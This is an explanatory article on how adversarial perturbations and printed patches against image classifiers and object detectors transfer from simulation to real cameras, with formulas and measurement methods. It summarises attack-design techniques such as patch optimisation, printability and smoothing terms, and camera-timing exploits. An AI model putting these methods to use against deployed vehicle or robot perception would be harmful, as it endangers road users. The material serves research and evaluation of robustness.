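# How well adversarial attacks transfer between simulated datasets and real sensor data

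## Attacks, simulated datasets and sensor data

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, or to an object in the scene, meant to make a machine-learning model fail. Most research concerns computer vision, particularly image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find. Cars, drones and robots act on the output of these models, so a sticker that hides a stop sign from a detector is a safety problem.

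In published work, researchers often compute an attack and score it on stored photographs or on simulated data, meaning sensor readings calculated from a model of the scene, such as images from a game engine. A deployed system instead works from sensor data, meaning readings from a physical camera, radar, or lidar (an instrument that measures distance with laser pulses).

### Pixel perturbations and patches

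Take an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a model with parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer departs from $y$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the image instead. In the notation of Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

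$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\theta,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The term $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a limit of 8, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) gives a one-step method that computes whether a brighter or a darker value for each pixel raises the loss, then changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction, so that $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. In its well-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice.

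A toy calculation shows why such small changes can be enough to alter a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and adds the results. An attack can change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every pixel changes by the full 0.03 with the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 4.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the total by about 0.01. Real networks are not this simple, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The attack depends on many small changes moving the total in the same direction, and printing, optics and distance can all disrupt this.

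*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack on any sensor, not just a camera, as a function that alters the signal enough to change the model's decision. The distortion must stay under a limit, and the altered signal must stay within the range of legitimate signals. The paper defines the attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that mislead the system. That rate needs a baseline for comparison, because a detector may miss the object even without an attack.

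An adversarial patch can use any colours, but it must fit inside a small region and its pattern must be fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). When they placed a printed sticker on a table and photographed the scene, the classifier labelled it a toaster with 99% confidence. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write the attacked image as $x_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{A}(x, p, \tau)$, where $p$ is the patch and $\tau$ stands for scale, rotation, viewpoint and illumination. The attacker does not control $\tau$ once the patch is in the street, so attackers usually optimise the patch over many random values of $\tau$ at once, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

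The two kinds of attack also require different access. A patch requires access only to the scene, while altering every pixel requires access to the image after the camera has recorded it. Modas and colleagues exclude attacks that alter every pixel from their survey because they consider an intruder with that much access a matter for ordinary computer security.

### A ladder of test data

Tests of adversarial attacks range from altering a data file to attacking a moving car. They differ in how many of the steps from object to decision are physical.

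| Test data | What is real | What is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed in a benchmark image | Scene, camera, photograph | The perturbation, added after the camera has done its work |
| Composited image | Scene, camera, photograph | The patch and its position, perspective and shading |
| Fully simulated scene | The model under test | Objects, light, patch and sensor |
| Printed object in front of a camera | Print, light, lens, image sensor | The pattern, before printing |
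| Moving system in closed loop | On a test track, everything except the pattern; in a simulator, the driving software | On a track, the pattern; in a simulator, the whole world around the software |

According to Winter and colleagues, changing pixels in a benchmark image is by far the most common way to attack object detectors, partly because it works on any suitable existing dataset.

A composited image is a real photograph into which software has inserted the attack, and its quality varies widely. In the simplest version, the researcher pastes an adversarial patch flat onto the photograph. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes tests with patches inserted into aerial photographs, run once without added weather and once with software-generated weather effects.

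For fully simulated scenes, many researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of putting a patch on a simulated pavement. A directly pasted patch has no shadow on it, although it lies in a shaded spot. A colour-corrected patch fits in better but still shows artefacts. A patch that the engine renders as a surface in the scene gets the same light, shadow and reflections as everything around it.

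Only that last version is simulated throughout, and papers that report testing in CARLA do not always use it. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies render the scene with a plain green rectangle and lay the patch over it afterwards. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the rectangle then makes the patch look different from frame to frame, which a printed patch would not do. They think this leads evaluations to overestimate how well attacks work.

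A physical test puts the attack in front of a real sensor, but this term, too, covers more than one set-up. Zhu and colleagues used two. In one, they printed whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the printouts, so the camera recorded a picture of a scene rather than the scene itself. In the other, they placed printed patches in indoor and outdoor scenes. In both kinds of test, researchers can run the model on the recordings later, without using its output to control anything.

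In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the sensor records next. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a simple example in CARLA, where a simulated car drives at 85 km/h and brakes once its detector reports a stop sign with enough confidence. The car stopped at the clean sign but drove past the attacked one. A closed-loop test can therefore be entirely simulated, so the ladder is a simplification. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They classify six parts of a test separately (road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation, vehicle dynamics, and the computer with its software), since a real car can drive among virtual traffic and a real control unit can process simulated images. They also do not assume that a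 test with more physical parts gives stronger evidence; that depends on which part the claim is about.

The least evidence comes from closed-loop driving with real vehicles. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies camera and lidar disturbances first to recorded datasets, then in hardware tests, and finally in actual driving. It notes that little earlier work had reached the last stage.

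### Three things called "transfer"

The word "transfer" in this literature has three meanings, and papers often slide between them.

The one-step recipe above needs the gradient of the loss, which is available only to someone who can inspect the model. An attack is white-box if the attacker computes it with access to the internals of the victim model (the model on which the attack is tested), and black-box if not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, regards white-box tests mainly as a way to examine the worst case and black-box attacks as the more practical threat. A black-box attacker can send the victim many queries and use its outputs to design the attack. The alternative, which relies on transfer between models, is to compute the attack on a surrogate model to which the attacker has full access and hope that the victim makes the same mistake.

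Attacks made against one network can also fool others, but not always. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch with different settings. Winter and colleagues, however, found that modern attacks on detectors transfer poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer type of network, even in tests that involved no camera or printer.

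Transfer between datasets can mean two things. For Szegedy and colleagues, it meant that the victim model had learned from different training images than the model used to compute the attack, and their examples often still fooled it. Other researchers mean that they computed the attack on one collection of images and tested it on another. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, computed their patch on the INRIA dataset and tested it on two others. One of these was COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. On COCO, a detector that had not been used to compute the patch scored 52 out of 100 for detection quality with a plain white square in the picture, and 32 with the patch.

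The remaining sense of transfer is from a file to the physical world. The transfer gap is the difference between an attack's effect on simulated data and its effect on sensor data. Evidence for this kind of transfer tends to be less quantitative. Zhu and colleagues give tables of scores for their benchmark images but show example pictures for the printed patches. This may be common practice, since *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that real-world assessments of patches are usually limited and qualitative.

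In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether printed stickers could hide signs from production cars. They computed the stop-sign stickers with three published methods on two surrogate models, both trained on COCO. They then put the stickers on a real sign on the roof of a parking structure and drove past it in two car models that recognise stop signs. Of the twelve combinations of method, surrogate and car, two worked in all three runs, both against the same car, and the other ten failed every time. With speed-limit signs and two further car models included, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

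Any one of three things could have caused the ten failures: the victim was a different model from the surrogate, the manufacturer had trained it on unknown data, and the attack had gone through a printer and a camera. The physical step is not the obvious cause, because Wang and colleagues had picked methods that had already worked in physical tests against other detectors. They suspect a different cause. Three of their four car models kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. But this memory cannot explain all the failures, because one of the two cars in the stop-sign tests did not show it, and all six attacks on that car failed.

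Isolating the effect of the physical step requires holding the model fixed. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on autonomous driving, comes close to this with ShapeShifter, an earlier attack that used printed stop signs against the Faster R-CNN detector. *SoK* regenerated the attack with the original code and ran it in a simulator against the same type of detector, at the same distances and angles. The attack succeeded in 12 of 15 positions, compared with 11 of 15 in the original paper. The matched conditions make the comparison clear, but 15 positions are too few to show more than rough agreement.

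### Why researchers simulate

Physical tests are slow and expensive. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), the attackers could see only the final output of a car's sign reader, and they expected few of their signs to transfer. Finding the ones that did might have meant printing hundreds of full-size signs, so they used a television in their tests to cut down on printing. Cornelius and colleagues, who had worked on ShapeShifter, wrote in *Talk Proposal* (2019) that they turned to simulation partly because they often had to go back and forth between designing, fabricating and testing.

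Safety limits what researchers can test with real cars. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on an empty roof, about a tenth of the speed of the simulated car that ran past its stop sign. To keep conditions comparable between runs, they also had to work on sunny afternoons between one and four o'clock and use a light meter. A simulator can repeat a scene from a stored configuration, and researchers can change the weather or the camera angle while keeping everything else the same. The images also come with correct labels, because the program placed every object. Liu and colleagues contrast this with APRICOT, a dataset of over a thousand photographs of printed patches, in which some objects are unlabeled.

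Simulated tests are much larger in scale than physical ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 9,726 simulated scenarios in its first set of experiments and 1,056 in its second, but only a limited set of trials with a physical vehicle. Phute and colleagues offer 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm, but ran only 100. In 14 of those 100, the detector missed the object without any attack, which is the baseline problem mentioned earlier. *AdvScene* (2026) describes a choice between realism and control, since photographs of printed patches are real but nobody can move the camera afterwards.

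Simulator errors can mislead in either direction. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where a failure in simulation does not occur in reality, from false confidence, where the simulator is less demanding than reality and real failures go undetected. For adversarial attacks, the corresponding questions are whether an attack that succeeds on simulated data also succeeds against a real sensor, and whether a model that withstands attacks on simulated data also withstands them in the world. Answering the first question does not answer the second. A single physical success is enough to show that a particular system is vulnerable under particular conditions, whereas a claim of robustness also covers attacks that nobody has tried, including any that exploit something the simulator leaves out.

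## Why an attack can weaken between a simulated image and a sensor

A digital adversarial patch passes through a printer, the air, a lens, an image sensor and several pieces of software before it reaches a detector, and each of these can alter the pattern. An attack can also weaken if the attacker computed it on a different model, or on different images, from those it is later used on.

### From the file to the model's input

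Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the processing stage where they enter, and a printed patch goes through every stage. The table compares such a patch, stage by stage, with one rendered as a surface in a game-engine simulator such as CARLA.

| Step | What happens to the pattern | In a typical game-engine simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Colours outside the printer's range change | Absent: the surface keeps the file's colours |
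| Surface and lighting | Creases, gloss and shadow alter parts of it | Shadow, light and reflections included; creases only if someone models them |
| Viewing angle | It becomes narrower and skewed | Included |
| Distance | It covers fewer pixels, and haze lowers its contrast | Pixel count included; haze depends on the fog settings |
| Lens and filter | Fine detail blurs | Partly, as optional image effects |
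| Motion | Detail smears along the direction of movement | Optional image effect |
| Sensor noise | Random errors hide weak contrasts | Usually absent unless the researcher adds it |
| Image signal processor | Colour, contrast and sharpness change again | The engine's own colour processing, not a particular camera's |
| Compression | Fine detail becomes coarser | Only if the researcher compresses the images |
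| Resizing | Neighbouring pixels merge | Included, since the model's own software does it |

A patch pasted onto a finished image skips every step down to the image signal processor, unless the researcher imitates them.

Printers cover a smaller range of colours than screens do, and even black ink reflects some light, so a printed patch usually has less contrast than the digital image. It may also crease or fall partly into shadow. According to Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, damage to one small segment of an ordinary patch can disable the whole pattern, because its segments work only in combination. They erased random blocks of the patch during optimisation to make the segments less dependent on each other.

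The effect of distance is easier to calculate. A flat patch of width $w$, facing a camera at distance $d$, spans

$$n = \frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera expressed in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, a patch 0.5 m wide spans 50 pixels at 10 m and 12.5 pixels at 40 m. Turning the patch by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies its width by roughly $\cos\varphi$, so at 40 m and 60° only about 6 pixels remain. Resizing takes a further share. If the camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 640 before detection, the patch that faced the camera at 40 m goes from 12.5 pixels to about 4.

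Suppose the designer drew this patch on a 300 by 300 pixel grid. At 10 m, each camera pixel covers a block of 6 by 6 design pixels, and at 40 m it covers 24 by 24. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one dark and one light stripe, so at 40 m, stripes narrower than 4 cm blend into an even tone or turn into false patterns.

Simulators get this pixel count right, but a distant object also looks different from a shrunken picture of a near one. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, name three reasons. The air scatters light, a filter in front of the sensor blurs the image before each sensor element averages the light falling on it, and the camera then adjusts sharpness and colour. They describe the effect of the air as

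$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $I_0$ is the object's colour close up, $S$ is the colour of the sky behind it, and $\beta$ depends on how hazy the air is. The sky term is the same for every part of the patch, so the difference between any two of its colours shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$.

To test how much this matters, they photographed printed pictures at seven distances from 4 to 40 m and compared the photographs with digital imitations. The error of plain shrinking grew with distance from about 0.11 to 0.16, while a model of the three effects with only 15 adjustable parameters stayed near 0.11. They then optimised patches for people to hold and photographed them from 3.5 to 41 m. Patches designed with plain shrinking hid the person in 22% of cases on average, compared with 5% for a random pattern. The better model raised this to 65%, and it rose to 74%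 when they also reserved coarse shapes for long range and fine texture for short range. Much of the earlier weakness at long range therefore came from optimising for images that a camera would never record, rather than from a physical limit.

Motion blur is worst at close range, where the patch has the most pixels. A car moving at 20 m/s with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, as might happen in poor light, travels 0.2 m while the shutter is open. A sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path appears $3f/d$ pixels from the centre of the image, so during the exposure it shifts by about 6 pixels when the car is 10 m away, but by only 0.4 pixels at 40 m.

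A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture by filling in colours, removing noise and correcting for the colour of the light. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* that this processing weakens attacks and that earlier methods ignored it. But when they digitally inserted eight kinds of patch and tested each under four simulated processor settings, the attack success rate was higher than on the original images in 31 of the 32 combinations. Part of this rise is unrelated to the attacks, because the rate for a patch of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%. Even so, the margin over random noise for AdvPatch, an early patch against person detectors, grew from 12.4 percentage points to between 14.4 and 23.4. The processor reliably changes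 the success rate, and the same printed patch can also succeed with one real camera and fail with another.

The effect of compression is just as hard to predict. Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, to photographs of their printed patches. The success rate of their best patch fell from 95.8% to 93.3%, while the rates for two simpler versions rose from about 70% to about 90%. With 120 photographs per patch, a rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but they do not explain it.

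### What the usual countermeasures address

Attackers try to allow for these changes while they are still designing the patch. In expectation over transformation, with $\mathcal{A}(x,p,\tau)$ again standing for image $x$ with patch $p$ inserted under conditions $\tau$, the attacker looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\,L(\mathcal{A}(x,p,\tau),\,\theta,\,y)\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. In practice, the software draws a batch of images and conditions at each step, averages the loss over them, and adjusts the patch to raise that average. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of this form against robots that follow written instructions, with random positions, skews and rotations of the patch.

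This method covers only the changes that the researcher includes in $\tau$, and the choice matters a great deal. *AdvScene* compared several choices by rendering patches into reconstructed scenes. Without random transformations, a patch hardly worked beyond the view it was computed for. Geometric changes alone recovered most of the benefit, whereas blur, noise and compression alone gave almost none. But the test favoured geometric changes because it varied the camera's position and settings. It left out printing, shadows and motion blur, so robustness to those effects could not improve a patch's score.

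Adding random variation to a simulation can make a printed patch less effective if the variation doesn't match the changes that occur in practice. Cheng, Hu and colleagues increased the random variation in colour and noise in an older patch method, hoping to cover the effects of distance. The printed patch's success rate fell from 22% at the original strength to 10% at three times that strength and 8% at ten times. Requiring a patch to work under changes that never occur leaves less freedom to optimise it for real conditions.

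The benefit of adding random weather during optimisation is less settled, because it depends on how the attack is measured. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* concludes that adding rain, fog and snow did not help, because in all six digital comparisons the resulting patches reduced the detector's confidence by less than patches optimised without weather. In the same comparisons, however, the weather-trained patches reduced detection accuracy by more.

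The non-printability score deals with the printer. The researcher prints a chart of colours, records how they come out, and collects the results in a set $C$. A common form of the score adds up how far each pixel of the patch is from its nearest printable colour:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p) = \sum_{i,j}\; \min_{c \in C}\, \| p_{i,j} - c \| .$$

Total variation deals with the loss of fine detail through blur, distance and resizing. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

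$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{\| p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j} \|^2 + \| p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j} \|^2 } .$$

A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has a very high total variation, and it turns grey from far away. Broad blocks of colour have a low total variation and stay visible at that distance. The attacker weights the total variation and printability scores and adds them to the loss that the optimisation minimises. The aerial study used weights of 0.01 for printability and 2.5 for total variation. One reason for the 2.5 weight was that the resulting patches looked less unnatural.

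In *AdvScene*, changing the printability weight between 0 and 0.5 made little difference, and more smoothing brought only small gains. The patches in that comparison were not printed, so the results show that requiring printable colours barely weakens an unprinted patch, but not whether the printability score helps once the patches are printed.

None of these formulas represents a particular camera's processor. Wei and colleagues trained a network to imitate such a processor, then alternated between improving the patch and changing the processor settings to make the patch less effective.

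### When the model or the data differ

A perturbation that reaches the victim model intact can still fail if the attacker computed it on another model. It can also fail if the attacker computed it on the victim model but from a simulated image, because a model's gradient depends on its input. A first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a linear function of small pixel changes, applies to both cases.

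Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the victim's loss at pixel value $i$ of the image it receives, and let $s_i$ be the gradient that the attacker computed. The one-step attack described earlier sets $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)$, which changes the victim's loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i).$$

Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, the pixel adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. Wherever the signs differ, it subtracts the same amount. Now let $q$ be the share of the victim's total absolute gradient, $\sum_i |g_i|$, that lies at pixels where the signs agree. Then

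$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\big[q-(1-q)\big]\sum_i |g_i| = (2q-1)\,\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

An attacker who knows the victim model's gradient has $q = 1$ and gets the full increase, so $2q-1$ is the fraction of the white-box effect that remains. This fraction is 40% at $q = 0.7$ and zero at $q = 0.5$. When $q$ is below 0.5, the perturbation improves the victim model's output.

$q$ weights each pixel by the size of its gradient because a wrong sign weakens the attack more where the gradient is larger. Suppose the victim's gradients at four pixels have sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the surrogate gets only the second sign wrong. Three of the four signs agree, but $q$ is 7/10, and the loss rises by $4 - 3 + 2 + 1 = 4$ units instead of the 10 it would rise if all four signs agreed.

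An experiment in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) gives another way to read the number. It set a share $k$ of the signs correctly and the rest at random. If the correct ones are a random selection, half of the rest will also be right on average, so $q = k + (1-k)/2$ and $2q - 1 = k$. An attacker with $q = 0.7$ is therefore about as well off as one who knows 40% of the signs and guesses the others.

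Losses in the camera weaken the perturbation further. If printing and haze halve the perturbation's contrast without otherwise changing it, the 40% falls to 20%.

Tests of printed patches by Cheng, Hu and colleagues suggest how much a change of model can weaken an attack. They computed a pattern on the detector YOLOv5 and tested it in the physical world against that detector and six others. The attack gained 69 points over a random pattern on YOLOv5 and 15 to 57 points on the others. All the tests involved a printer and a camera, so the drop comes mainly from the change of model. A patch computed on two other detectors together succeeded at least 75% of the time against each of the remaining five. This fits the derivation, because optimising against two models favours changes that work against both, and those changes are more likely to work against a third.

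The fraction $2q-1$ has serious limits as a predictor of attack success because the straight-line assumption holds only for small changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of 63% to 69% for the one-step attack on a large set of photographs as $\epsilon$ went from 2 to 32. This sixteenfold increase in the permitted change barely affected the error rate, whereas under the straight-line formula the loss would rise sixteenfold. The assumption fits a patch even less well, since a patch replaces pixels outright.

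The rise in loss also does not determine the success rate. Suppose a white-box attack raises the loss by 10 and a black-box attack raises it by 4, or 40% as much. If the label changes once the loss has risen by 2, both attacks succeed. If it changes at a rise of 5, only the white-box attack succeeds. A black-box attack that keeps 40% of the rise can therefore have almost any success rate, depending on how close the images are to the point where their labels change.

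The formula also applies only to attacks that use just the sign of the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that taking the sign turns the perturbation away from the gradient's direction. Their corrected version did 9.5% better on average against black-box models.

Lu and colleagues instead explain transfer between models through features, the internal numbers into which a network converts an image. They found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one robot model's features from those of another. If two models are related in this way, a large enough shift in the surrogate's features must also shift the victim's. They prove a lower limit on the victim's shift, but it is useful only when the linear formula passes on changes in every direction and leaves little variation unexplained. The second condition is doubtful,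 since about 35% of the variation is unexplained. Even if the victim's features shift, the robot may not act wrongly.

### Why the gap can go either way

Most of these losses would make an attack do better in simulation than on a real sensor, so a positive transfer gap is a reasonable first guess, but a simulation can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In one test, *AdvScene* pasted a patch, corrected for perspective, onto rendered views and compared the results with photographs of the printed patch from the same positions. Within a metre of the object and at angles of 45° or more, the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of views and the printed one in 0.2%. At the same distance but nearly face-on, the printed patch did better, with 63% against 50%. These opposite errors partly cancel in the averages over all views, which were 52% and 45%.

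Rendered images may be easier to attack because they contain little noise and the adversarial pattern looks nearly the same in every frame. A detector trained on photographs may also assign rendered objects lower confidence scores even without an attack. Reporting attack gain excludes the objects the detector would have missed anyway, but it does not remove the whole effect, because scores just above the detection threshold are easier to push below it.

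Conditions that weaken an adversarial pattern can also make a detector less reliable on real images. For *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on roadside pedestrian detectors, researchers filmed a person walking at distances of 5 to 30 m. Under attack, the detectors' confidence fell steadily with distance, because the person also covers fewer pixels and stands out less from the noise. The effect was greatest for one-stage detectors, which find and label objects in a single pass. In tests by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, older patches had lost their effect at such distances. The outcome at a given distance depends on whether the patch or the evidence of a person weakens first.

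Real cameras also have weaknesses that attacks can exploit. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) notes that earlier physical attacks treated the lens, sensor and image signal processor as steps to survive. The paper instead makes the camera part of the target, using small differences in processing to attack individual camera types. Many cameras also record an image row by row, a design called a rolling shutter. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes an attack that uses this timing to create disturbances that mislead a classifier but are invisible to people. Other attacks interfere with a camera's exposure or with the timing of a lidar's laser pulses. A simulator that computes the whole image at once, in finished colours, has no row timing or camera-specific processor for such attacks to exploit.

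## How transfer is measured

The same trials can suggest that an attack keeps most of its effect or almost none of it when moved from simulated data to a real sensor, depending on the formula, the control, and how the researchers chose and counted the trials.

### Differences, ratios and controls

Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the attack success rate on simulated data and $p_{\text{phys}}$ the rate in a physical test. The two simplest measures are the difference and the ratio:

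$$D = p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{phys}}, \qquad R = \frac{p_{\text{phys}}}{p_{\text{sim}}} .$$

An attack whose success rate falls from 90% in simulation to 60% on real data loses 30 points, as does one that falls from 40% to 10%, but the first keeps 67% of its simulated success rate and the second only 25%. This ratio is unreliable when the simulated rate is small, because a change from 2% to 4% counts as a doubling. *AdvScene* reports "consistency", defined as $1-|p_{\text{sim}}-p_{\text{phys}}|$. This measure doesn't show which rate was higher, and an attack that nearly always fails in both settings scores close to 100%. Computing it from averages can also hide errors that differ by viewing angle.

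None of these measures allows for failures that would have happened anyway. Attack gain does, by subtracting the failure rate $c$ of a control:

$$G = p - c .$$

The control can be the same scene without the attack, or with a harmless pattern in its place. *AdvScene* reports attack gain for attacks that only have to make the model's answer wrong, because a difficult view can do that without an attack. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, so it rarely succeeds by accident.

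An invented example shows how much the control can matter:

| | Simulated data | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the attack | 90% | 60% |
| Failure rate with a random pattern | 10% | 45% |
| Attack gain | 80 points | 15 points |

The ratio of the gains is 15/80, or 19%, while the ratio of the success rates is 67%. The success rates overstate how well the attack transfers because the model failed almost half the time in the physical test even with a meaningless pattern in the scene, perhaps because the object was far away or badly lit.

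A high control rate also limits the possible gain. If the model already fails in 45% of trials, an attack can add at most 55 percentage points. Dividing the gain by $1-c$ corrects for this and gives the share of otherwise successful trials that the attack made fail, assuming it never turned a failure into a success. In the example, this share is 89% on simulated data and 27% in the physical test.

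In one of the earliest physical experiments, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and attacked pictures, photographed them with a phone, and ran a classifier on the photographs. One attack changed each picture in many small steps towards the label the classifier considered least likely. With changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier got 99.0% of the attacked files and 40.0% of their photographs wrong. It also got 20.6% of the clean files and 28.9% of the clean photographs wrong. After subtracting these clean error rates, the attack added 78 points of error on the files and 11 on the photographs, so it kept 14% of its effect. The ratio of the raw error rates is 40%. A one-step attack under the same limit added 49 points on the files and 43 on the photographs, keeping 89% of its effect.

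### Paired outcomes and the destruction rate

An attack's success rates in simulation and in reality can't show whether it worked in the same scenes. Suppose it works in 50 of 100 simulated scenes, but in reality it works only in the other 50. The two rates are equal, yet the simulated result was wrong for every scene. If each simulated scene is matched with a real one, researchers can count how often the attack worked in both, only in simulation, only in reality, or in neither.

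Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, provide data for such a table. They trained three kinds of steering network to drive a model car, one-sixteenth of full size, around an indoor track, and a simulated car around a copy of that track. They then used software to add an adversarial perturbation to the camera images as the car drove. There were 36 attack configurations, each with one lap in each setting. If any departure from the track counts as a success for the attack, their published totals give:

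| | Attack works on the physical car | Attack fails on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack works in simulation** | 22 | 10 |
| **Attack fails in simulation** | 0 | 4 |

The attack success rate was 89% in simulation and 61% on the physical car, a difference of 28 points. The outcomes matched in 26 of 36 configurations (72%), but unrelated outcomes with the same two success rates would match 59% of the time. Splitting the results by simulated outcome is more informative. Of the 32 attacks that worked in simulation, 22 also worked on the car, so about a third were false alarms. All four attacks that failed in simulation also failed on the car, but four cases are a weak basis for trusting simulation when it shows an attack failing.

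The count also depends on what researchers treat as the same outcome. Stocco and colleagues gave each lap a severity score, which was higher if the car never returned to the track and if it left it early in the lap. By that score, only 20 of the 36 configurations matched, and in the other 16 the simulated result was worse.

The destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, uses only the top row of such a table. It is the share of digitally successful attacks that stop working after printing and photographing:

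$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{\text{adv}}, y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{\text{adv}}), y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{\text{adv}}, y^k)} .$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the model labels the image correctly and 0 if not, $\overline{C}$ is the reverse, and $T$ stands for printing and photographing. The denominator counts the pictures that the model gets right when clean and wrong when attacked. The numerator counts how many of these it gets right again after the attacked version is printed and photographed. For the table above, the rate is 10/32, or 31%. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) uses this rate to compare camera distances and angles. If the rate is higher at 2 m than at 1 m, the perturbation is less effective at 2 m.

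The destruction rate leaves out attacks that fail on the file but work in front of the camera. It also doesn't control for errors caused by photographing the image. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' tests with very small changes, the rate was 93.1%, so 6.9% of the attacks appeared to survive. But the classifier also got 7.8% of the clean photographs wrong, which means the attack no longer had a measurable effect.

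### Scores for object detectors

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and reports the box only if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors compute a separate objectness score, the confidence that the box contains any object at all. Many patches are designed to lower this number, so it is a natural thing to measure. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* measures it in two ways. For digital images, it uses the average objectness reduction rate. If $s_k$ is the score of detection $k$ without the patch and $\hat{s}_k$ the score with it, then over $M$ detections

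$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{s_k-\hat{s}_k}{s_k} .$$

This requires the same image with and without the patch, which is hard to get from a drone. For the outdoor tests, the study instead uses the objectness score ratio, which divides the average score over all frames with the patch, $\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}$, by the average over all frames without it, $\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

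AORR and $1-\text{OSR}$ are both high for a strong attack, but they can differ even on identical data. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.8 and another's from 0.2 to 0.02. The reductions are 11% and 90%, so AORR is 51%. The average score falls from 0.55 to 0.41, so $1-\text{OSR}$ is only 25%. Subtracting one from the other would give a transfer gap of about 25 points, even though the data are identical.

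A lower score also doesn't mean the detector missed the car. If the score falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car.

Average precision takes detections into account across all thresholds. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, but usually reduces precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision $P$ against recall $r$,

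$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 P(r)\,dr ,$$

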